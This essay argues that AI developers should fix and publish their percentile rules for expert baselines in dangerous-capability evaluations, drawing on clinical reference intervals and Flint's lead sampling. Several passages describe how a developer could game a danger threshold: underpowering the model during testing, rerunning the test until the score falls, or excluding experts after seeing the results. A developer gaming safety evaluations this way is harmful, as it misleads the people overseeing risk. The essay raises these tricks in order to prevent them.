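A doctor compares a patient's blood result with a reference interval, usually the range that contains the middle 95 percent of results from healthy people. *Defining, Establishing, and Verifying Reference Intervals in the Clinical Laboratory* (2010), a guideline from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), explains how to set one. The laboratory sorts the results from n people and takes those at positions 0.025(n + 1) and 0.975(n + 1), the type 6 formula. With 120 people, the positions are 3.025 and 117.975, which the guideline rounds to 3 and 118. For the liver enzyme ALT, the interval was 10 to 55 units per liter in 120 male medical students and 6 to 46 in 120 female students.

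The formula needs only 39 people, because 0.025 × (39 + 1) is 1 and the lowest result then marks the lower limit. But each limit would then depend on one person, who might be unusual. CLSI asks for at least 120 people so that the laboratory can put a 90 percent confidence interval around each limit. The chance that all 120 are above the true lower limit is 0.975^120, or 4.8 percent, just under the 5 percent that such an interval allows on each side. A 95 percent interval requires 146 people and a 99 percent interval requires 210.

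A sample of 120 doesn't guarantee a precise limit. The 90 percent confidence interval for the men's upper ALT limit runs from 51 to 69, which is 40 percent as wide as the reference interval. The guideline cites a recommendation to keep that figure below 20 percent. *An innovative approach based on real-world big data mining* calls 120 far too few for measurements that vary a lot between people.

Some groups, such as newborns, are hard to recruit. A laboratory that samples fewer than 120 people can either report only the percentiles its sample supports or use what CLSI calls the robust method, which gives less weight to results far from the center. On random subsets of 80 students, this method gave limits similar to those from all 120. With 40 students, the confidence interval for the lower limit of calcium was almost as wide as the whole reference interval. CLSI is reluctant to recommend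 the method for samples smaller than 80 except in extreme cases.

A laboratory can also borrow an interval from another laboratory or a manufacturer and check it on 20 healthy people it recruits itself. It accepts the interval if no more than two of them fall outside. If three or four do, it tests another 20 and applies the same limit of two. This procedure rejects a correct interval just under 1 percent of the time. But if 10 percent of the local population falls outside the borrowed interval, twice as many as should, the laboratory will still accept it about 87 percent of the time.

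CLSI considers the choice of formula less important than choosing suitable people, testing enough of them and handling their samples properly. For well-studied tests, it recommends writing the exclusion criteria before collecting any blood, but it allows laboratories to exclude people afterward for new tests, where nobody yet knows what affects the result. If a laboratory deletes outliers, it must recruit replacements until it again has 120 acceptable results.

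Safety evaluators shouldn't copy the guideline's test for outliers, which deletes the most extreme result if its distance from the next one is at least a third of the whole range. In Flint, the highest result was 104 ppb and the next was 43, a gap of more than half the range. The test would have deleted the 104 and left 70 samples, the one case in which the percentile formula decides the outcome. An isolated value in a study of healthy people may come from someone who is ill, but in a survey of lead it may come from the home in most danger, and in a panel of experts from the best expert.

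### What a safety evaluator can copy

Before recruiting anyone, a developer can fix the formula, the grounds for excluding an expert and the smallest acceptable sample. For example, it might commit to reporting the 80th percentile, calculated with the Hyndman-Fan type 8 formula, from at least 14 experts, the smallest sample that gives a 95 percent upper confidence bound on that percentile. It might exclude an expert only for something staff can check without seeing the score, such as using a forbidden AI tool, and replace anyone it excludes. The clinical laboratories' minimum sample of 120 does not apply here, because they estimate percentiles much closer to the extremes.

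The rule also has to work when recruitment falls short. Flint originally needed 100 samples but got 71, and the regulation had no clear instruction for that number. All nine Hyndman-Fan definitions give an 80th percentile for any sample size, so naming one avoids the problem.

The rule should also cover rounding error. In an example from *Beware the Argument*, a 90th percentile that should have been exactly 15 ppb came out as 15.000000000000028, so the program counted it as above the limit. *Theory meets practice* suggests treating numbers as equal when they differ only by this kind of error.

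A developer that borrows another organization's 80th percentile threshold could adapt CLSI's check on 20 people by testing 20 new experts. About four of them should score above the threshold. A developer that accepts any number from one to seven would reject a correct threshold about 4 percent of the time. But if the borrowed score is really the 65th percentile of the new experts' population, the developer would still accept it 60 percent of the time. Laboratories like the check because testing 20 people is much cheaper than testing 120. A developer would save little if the original panel had only twelve people, and could use the 20 experts to set its own threshold.

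### Where the comparison breaks down

The lead limit is 15 ppb in every city, regardless of the samples, and the percentile describes the water being tested. The closest equivalent in AI is comparing the 95th percentile of a model's harm scores with a fixed limit. A threshold taken from experts' scores is more like a clinical reference interval, because both are calculated from the results of the people tested.

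But because clinical results measure a physical quantity, a laboratory can change its equipment without starting again. It runs the same patients' samples on the old and new machines and fits a line to the pairs of results. In one of CLSI's examples, the new results are about 1.57 times the old ones, so an interval of 50 to 150 becomes 78 to 235. The laboratory can make this conversion without testing any healthy people, although CLSI advises a check on about 20.

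An AI developer replacing a test that is no longer useful might try something similar, giving the old and new questions to several models, fitting a line to their scores, and using it to convert the experts' threshold. This would work only if difficulty changed by the same amount for people as for models. That may not hold, since question writers' difficulty ratings on GPQA-Diamond are only weakly related to models' results. The 36.4 percent threshold applies to one set of questions, so a new set needs new scores from experts.

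The populations also differ in how clearly they can be defined. A utility can in principle list every home with a lead pipe, and a laboratory can define a healthy adult by a questionnaire and an examination. There is no comparable list of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments, and requiring a PhD is a convenient criterion that doesn't settle who belongs to the group. The regulation clearly defined Flint's target population, but the city didn't know which homes belonged to it, and its percentile was misleading.

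### Whether a fixed rule can be gamed or become outdated

A public limit gives those who must meet it a reason to report a number just inside it. A utility exceeds the lead limit only if its reading is above 15 ppb, so a reading of exactly 15 ppb passes. Andarge, Ghanem and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Threshold Manipulation in the Presence of Rounding*, developed a way to distinguish suspicious clusters of reports at a threshold from those that ordinary rounding produces. UMass Amherst's *Questionable Lead Reporting for Drinking Water Virtually Vanished After Flint Water Crisis* summarizes their results for 2011 to 2020. Before 2016, about 3 percent of medium-sized water systems and 0.5 percent of small ones reported levels exactly at a federal threshold, a pattern unlikely to arise by chance. The study does not allege deliberate fraud.

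A utility can also follow the percentile formula but change how the samples are taken. Flint told residents to run their taps for at least five minutes before the six-hour wait that precedes sampling, which can wash lead out of the pipes. When New York schools retested their taps without similar flushing, nine times as many taps had lead above 15 ppb, according to Langkjær-Bain. A developer that wanted to keep a model below a threshold could likewise test it with fewer tools or less time than it would have in real use.

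These tricks are a reason to specify more of the procedure in advance. A developer with no fixed rule doesn't need them, because it can choose a convenient formula or drop inconvenient experts once it knows the model's score. A fixed rule also makes some kinds of manipulation detectable. Economists could look for clusters at the lead thresholds because about 50,000 water systems reported against the same numbers. The clusters almost disappeared after Flint brought public attention and new federal guidance. A developer that tests a few models a year won't leave such a pattern, so outsiders would need to see the individual scores and the reasons for each exclusion.

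Rules fixed in advance do become outdated, and in 2024 the federal government lowered the 15 ppb limit, which was more than 30 years old, to 10 ppb. Utilities have until November 2027 to comply. NRDC's *Groups Head to Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule* (2026) reports that a trade association of utilities is challenging the new rule in court. Flint would have exceeded the new limit even with its exclusions, since every definition puts the 90th percentile of the remaining 69 samples between 11 and 13 ppb. The new rule also stops utilities from diluting their results. A utility that fills out its sample with lower-risk homes must use only the highest results, up to the required number.

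AI tests become outdated much faster than lead limits, and OpenAI was already considering retiring TroubleshootingBench five months after the GPT-5.5 card. A developer can therefore set a date for reviewing the rule and apply any change only to models it hasn't yet tested. It can also report the first of those models under both the old rule and the new one, so readers can tell a change in the model from a change in the threshold.

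Developers shouldn't wait for the review date to address a flaw that makes a dangerous model look safe. The percentile rule can set the minimum they must do and still leave them free to act on other evidence. In Flint, the filtered home's reading of 104 ppb may not have belonged in the calculation, but it was almost seven times the limit, in a house with children. The rule for calculating the percentile didn't prevent officials from investigating the house.

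## Writing the percentile into the evaluation report

A developer that chooses its percentile rule in advance still has to publish the rule and enough detail about the experts for readers to check the result. Many papers comparing AI models with people leave out simpler facts, such as how many people took the test.

### What reports say about human baselines now

In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduced benchmarks for answering questions about images. For each paper, they recorded whether there was a human baseline, its accuracy, the number of participants, and viewing conditions such as time limits and screen size. They used a language model to help find the relevant passages and checked every entry by hand.

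Of the 101 papers, 52 (51.5 percent) had no human evaluation. Another 28 (27.7 percent) gave a human score but not the number of participants, which only about a fifth of the papers reported. One paper gave a time limit and one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues note that some of these human studies may have been careful but poorly documented. Even so, nobody can calculate an interval for a percentile without the sample size.

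They also measured how much the missing details matter by giving people the same questions under four viewing conditions. Online participants averaged 66.9 percent when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds and the question only afterward, and 81.0 percent when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 models, 13 beat the people in the first of these conditions and six beat them in the second.

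That 14-point gap is larger than the 10 points between the lowest and highest of the nine Hyndman-Fan thresholds in the twelve-expert example. But no safety evaluator would limit experts to an 80-millisecond glimpse, and the two conditions without a time limit differed by only 5.2 points. In a biology test, the comparable details are how long the experts had, what they could look up and how they were paid.

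Safety reports have also been incomplete. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, graded the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three covered versions of the same virology test. Only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, but it omitted human scores, which OpenAI and Anthropic both gave.

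Reed and colleagues then added published human scores to Google DeepMind's chart of six tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above the experts on three and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. But on the virology test, the experts had taken a harder version than the model, so that comparison favored the model. The three reports date from spring 2025, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was improving. A year later, the GPT-5.5 card still had similar gaps.

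### Advice on recruiting and testing people

Kevin Wei and colleagues addressed these problems in *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations* (2025). *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, relies heavily on their advice. It cites them for these recommendations:

- Choose the number of people with a power calculation, which estimates how large a sample is needed to detect a given difference.
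- Recruit in a way that avoids selection bias.
- Give people enough time, suitable tools and a good reason to try hard.
- Disclose any changes made to the test for human participants.
- Report comparable statistics, with uncertainty, for people and models.

A developer can use a power calculation to estimate how many experts a percentile claim requires. Suppose a model truly outscores 90 percent of experts, and the developer wants to show that it is above the 80th percentile. A one-sided test at the 5 percent level needs about 80 experts to have an 80 percent chance of showing this. Few developers will recruit that many virologists, but they can learn from the calculation beforehand that a dozen are too few.

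The report also has to state which population the human comparison group represents. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which suits a test of general ability. But on a virology test, a model could beat nearly all such adults and still rank low among virologists, so readers could infer little about the danger from "the 95th percentile of humans".

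### Crawford's six standards

Neuropsychologists have a standard written specifically for percentiles. In 2009 John Crawford, Paul Garthwaite and Daniel Slick proposed six rules for tables that convert patients' test scores to percentile ranks:

1. Name the definition of percentile rank.
2. Use the mid-rank rule.
3. Give a 95 percent interval for each rank.
4. Explain what the interval means.
5. Consider adding a 90 percent interval.
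6. Match the rounding to the rank.

The first two rules deal with ties, which can move a rank by 30 points on a short test. The fourth is necessary because readers may think the interval accounts for luck in the patient's own performance, when it reflects only the limited number of people in the sample. A 90 percent interval is useful when only one end matters, since it leaves a 5 percent risk on each side. Rounding matters most at the extremes, where the 1st percentile means one person in 100 and the 0.1th means one in 1,000. With twelve experts, a rank of 83.3 should appear as 83, because the decimal adds nothing to "ten of 12."

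All six rules also apply to a model's rank among experts, but they leave out much of what a safety evaluation needs. They concern a patient's single score, so they don't cover averaging several runs or handling groups of related questions. They also cover only the conversion from scores to ranks, so a developer could follow all six without naming the quantile formula used to calculate its threshold.

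In *The interpretation and communication neuropsychological test scores*, Willems, Slama and colleagues (2025) found no consensus in neuropsychology on which scores count as abnormal or what to call them. They propose standard labels and a decision tree for choosing between percentiles and other statistics based on the normative sample. AI developers have a similar problem. OpenAI, for example, gave its 54 percent baseline two labels.

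### What STREAM asks for

STREAM has 28 criteria, each with a minimum for half credit and further requirements for full credit. The information has to be in the model report itself, so a link to the paper that introduced the benchmark doesn't count. Three criteria cover human baselines.

| Criterion | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number of people; their field and their education or experience | How the developer recruited them; likely sampling bias |
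| Scores | A suitable summary statistic | An uncertainty measure; a reason for any statistic other than the mean or the one used for the model; differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed; resources available | Incentives; time actually spent; any problems during testing |

Other criteria ask for the number of model runs, the score thresholds, and whether the developer set those thresholds before testing.

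A report can meet the criteria briefly. *AwarenessBench* (2026), which tests cognitive abilities in language models, describes the test conditions for its three groups of 12 people in a few sentences. The test took up to five hours. Participants could use calculators and electronic dictionaries but not search engines or chatbots, and earned $70 if their answers passed quality checks.

The GPT-5.5 card's entry on TroubleshootingBench would get half credit for scores, because it gives the 36.4 percent threshold without an interval, and no credit for conditions, because OpenAI does not state how long the experts had.

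None of the three criteria requires a quantile formula or a tie rule. The closest requirement is to give a reason for using a statistic other than the mean. Warrier and colleagues give such a reason for AutumnBench's 80th percentiles but don't name the formula. STREAM also requires the number of questions, but not whether they come in related groups. A developer could therefore get full credit and still publish a threshold that readers can't reproduce.

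More general guidance doesn't fill the gap. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, advises evaluators to document their metrics, datasets and protocols. A quantile formula arguably belongs under metrics, but a developer that has accepted its software's default may not know there is a formula to document. Another standard would probably help little, since *Evaluation Cards* (2026) already lists more than 40 papers and guides on evaluation and reporting. It would be simpler to add the quantile formula, the tie rule and the grouping of questions to STREAM.

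### A full entry for the twelve-expert example

Suppose the twelve experts each took a test of 20 pass/fail questions, two on each of ten laboratory protocols. A model took the same test five times and averaged 42 percent. The developer had decided before testing to use the mean of five runs and a type 8 threshold. The scores and all the details below are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | Mean score of 42%, one point below the experts' 80th percentile; too close to settle |
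| Experts | 12 virologists with PhDs, recruited through professional societies; one attempt each at all 20 questions |
| Conditions | Four hours; internet access but no AI tools; flat fee plus a bonus for high scores |
| Count | The model's mean beat 10 of the 12 experts |
| Percentile rank | 83 under the mid-rank rule; 95% Wilson interval 55 to 95 |
| Threshold | 43%, the 80th percentile under Hyndman-Fan type 8, chosen before testing |
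| Interval for the threshold | 30% to 65%, the 7th and 12th scores; coverage at least 91% |
| Ties | No expert tied with the model's mean; no ties at the two scores that determine the threshold |
| Questions | 20, in ten pairs; worth about 13 unrelated questions if the correlation within pairs is 0.5 |
| Model runs | Five, scoring 30, 40, 40, 45 and 55; standard error between runs 4 points |
| Other definitions | Above the threshold under types 1 to 5 and 7; below it under types 6, 8 and 9 |
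| Experts' scores | 10, 15, 20, 20, 25, 25, 30, 30, 30, 40, 55, 65 |

The model has a rank of 83 among these twelve people but is below the estimated 80th percentile for all such experts. A report that gives both numbers should explain this difference in a sentence, or readers will assume that one is a mistake.

The one-point margin means little, because two of the five listed runs beat the threshold and three didn't. A developer that ran the test once could have reported either result. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), OpenAI said most evaluation scores vary by a few percentage points depending on the model checkpoint, the software around the model and the run. The article also quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who use "benchmaxxing" for repeating a test under different conditions until the score improves.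 With a danger threshold, a developer may be tempted to repeat the test until the score falls. Fixing the number of runs and publishing all of them prevents this.

Unlike the entry, a one-line claim such as "The model scored above the 80th percentile of human experts" wouldn't tell readers that there were only twelve experts or that the result depended on the formula. A developer using R's default formula could make this claim, and one using SPSS's could claim the opposite from the same data.

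The full twelve-field entry can go in an appendix, and the report's summary can give the result in one sentence: "The model averaged 42 percent, beating 10 of 12 experts but falling one point short of their estimated 80th percentile, a gap too small to show which side of that percentile it is on."

### When to publish scores or a count instead

For a group of a few dozen people, the sorted scores are the most useful thing a developer can publish, because they fit on one line and readers can calculate any percentile from them. Outsiders could check Flint's lead figure under all nine definitions only because somebody had published the 71 results. For larger groups, the scores on either side of the threshold and at the ends of its interval are enough.

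When the sample can't support a percentile, for instance because most of the experts tied, the report should give a plain count instead. A count from matched comparisons also works when the experts answered different questions.

*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, has too few experts per task to report percentiles. It recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each task, and used the best human attempt as the baseline. If two attempts are random draws from those that such experts would make, the better one beats two-thirds of them on average, with a 95 percent range from the 16th percentile to the 99th. With three attempts the average rises to three-quarters, so the baseline gets harder to beat as more people try the task. "The model beat both experts who attempted this task" is therefore clearer than "the model exceeded the expert baseline,"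 which leaves out the number of experts.

### Protecting a few identifiable experts

A developer might object that publishing scores would expose the experts. Twelve virologists may know one another, and a low score could embarrass one of them. TasteVal's experts had recently worked at organizations such as NVIDIA and the University of Oxford, and each had research experience directly related to the task. With only two experts on a task, a colleague might guess who got which score.

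The risk comes mostly from linking scores to other details. If a report gives the average score of its two microbiologists, each can work out the other's score from their own. A developer can avoid this by publishing the sorted scores for the whole group and describing the experts' backgrounds separately. When recruiting experts, it can also ask for permission to publish their scores anonymously, which is much easier than asking afterward. Releasing individual results is normal in research on human subjects, and Kang and colleagues plan to release all 35,136 responses from their 153 participants.

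If some experts still object, the developer can publish fewer scores. In the twelve-expert example, the type 8 threshold depends only on the 10th and 11th scores, and its interval only on the 7th and 12th. Readers can check both from those four scores, while the six lowest, which people are most likely to want hidden, stay private. Publishing the nine thresholds instead of any scores would not hide much, because readers could work out the 9th, 10th and 11th scores from them.

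If even four scores are too many to publish, an outside body can check the calculation. STREAM lets developers withhold sensitive details if they show them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include its statement in the report. Readers then have to trust that party and can't try a different formula themselves, so the party should state whether the result would change under any of the other definitions.

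### Whether the formula matters if the threshold was a judgment

Another objection is that this detail gives a false impression of precision. Nobody derived the 80th percentile from a theory of biological risk. OpenAI calls its threshold "indicative" and weighs it with other evidence, so arguing over whether to use type 7 or type 8 might seem pointless.

The choice of percentile matters more than the choice of formula. Under type 8, the 75th percentile of the twelve experts is 36 percent and the 85th is 52 percent, a difference of 16 points. At the 80th percentile, the nine formulas span only 10 points. None of the formulas gives a reason to choose the 80th percentile over the 75th or 85th. A threshold like 36.4 percent also implies more precision than twelve experts can provide, so a developer could reasonably round it to 36.

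But readers can see that OpenAI chose the 80th percentile, and they can argue for a different one. If the report doesn't name the quantile formula, they can't question that choice, and a developer could change the formula between models without anyone noticing. Naming the formula takes a few words. It doesn't imply that the threshold is precise, because the interval next to the threshold, from 30 to 65 percent in the twelve-expert example, shows that it isn't.

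Reed and colleagues take a similar view of thresholds in general. They accept that developers may have good reasons to judge the evidence as a whole, and they don't ask for binding rules. But they want developers to state publicly, before testing, what results would indicate a substantially higher risk, and to revise that view openly if new information emerges.

A developer that considers its threshold rough can publish a range instead of a single number. For the twelve experts, it might do further testing on any model that scores above 36 percent, the lowest of the nine thresholds, and treat any model above 46 percent as exceeding all nine. The model at 42 percent would then get further testing whichever definition the developer used. The range accounts for differences between the definitions but not for sampling error.
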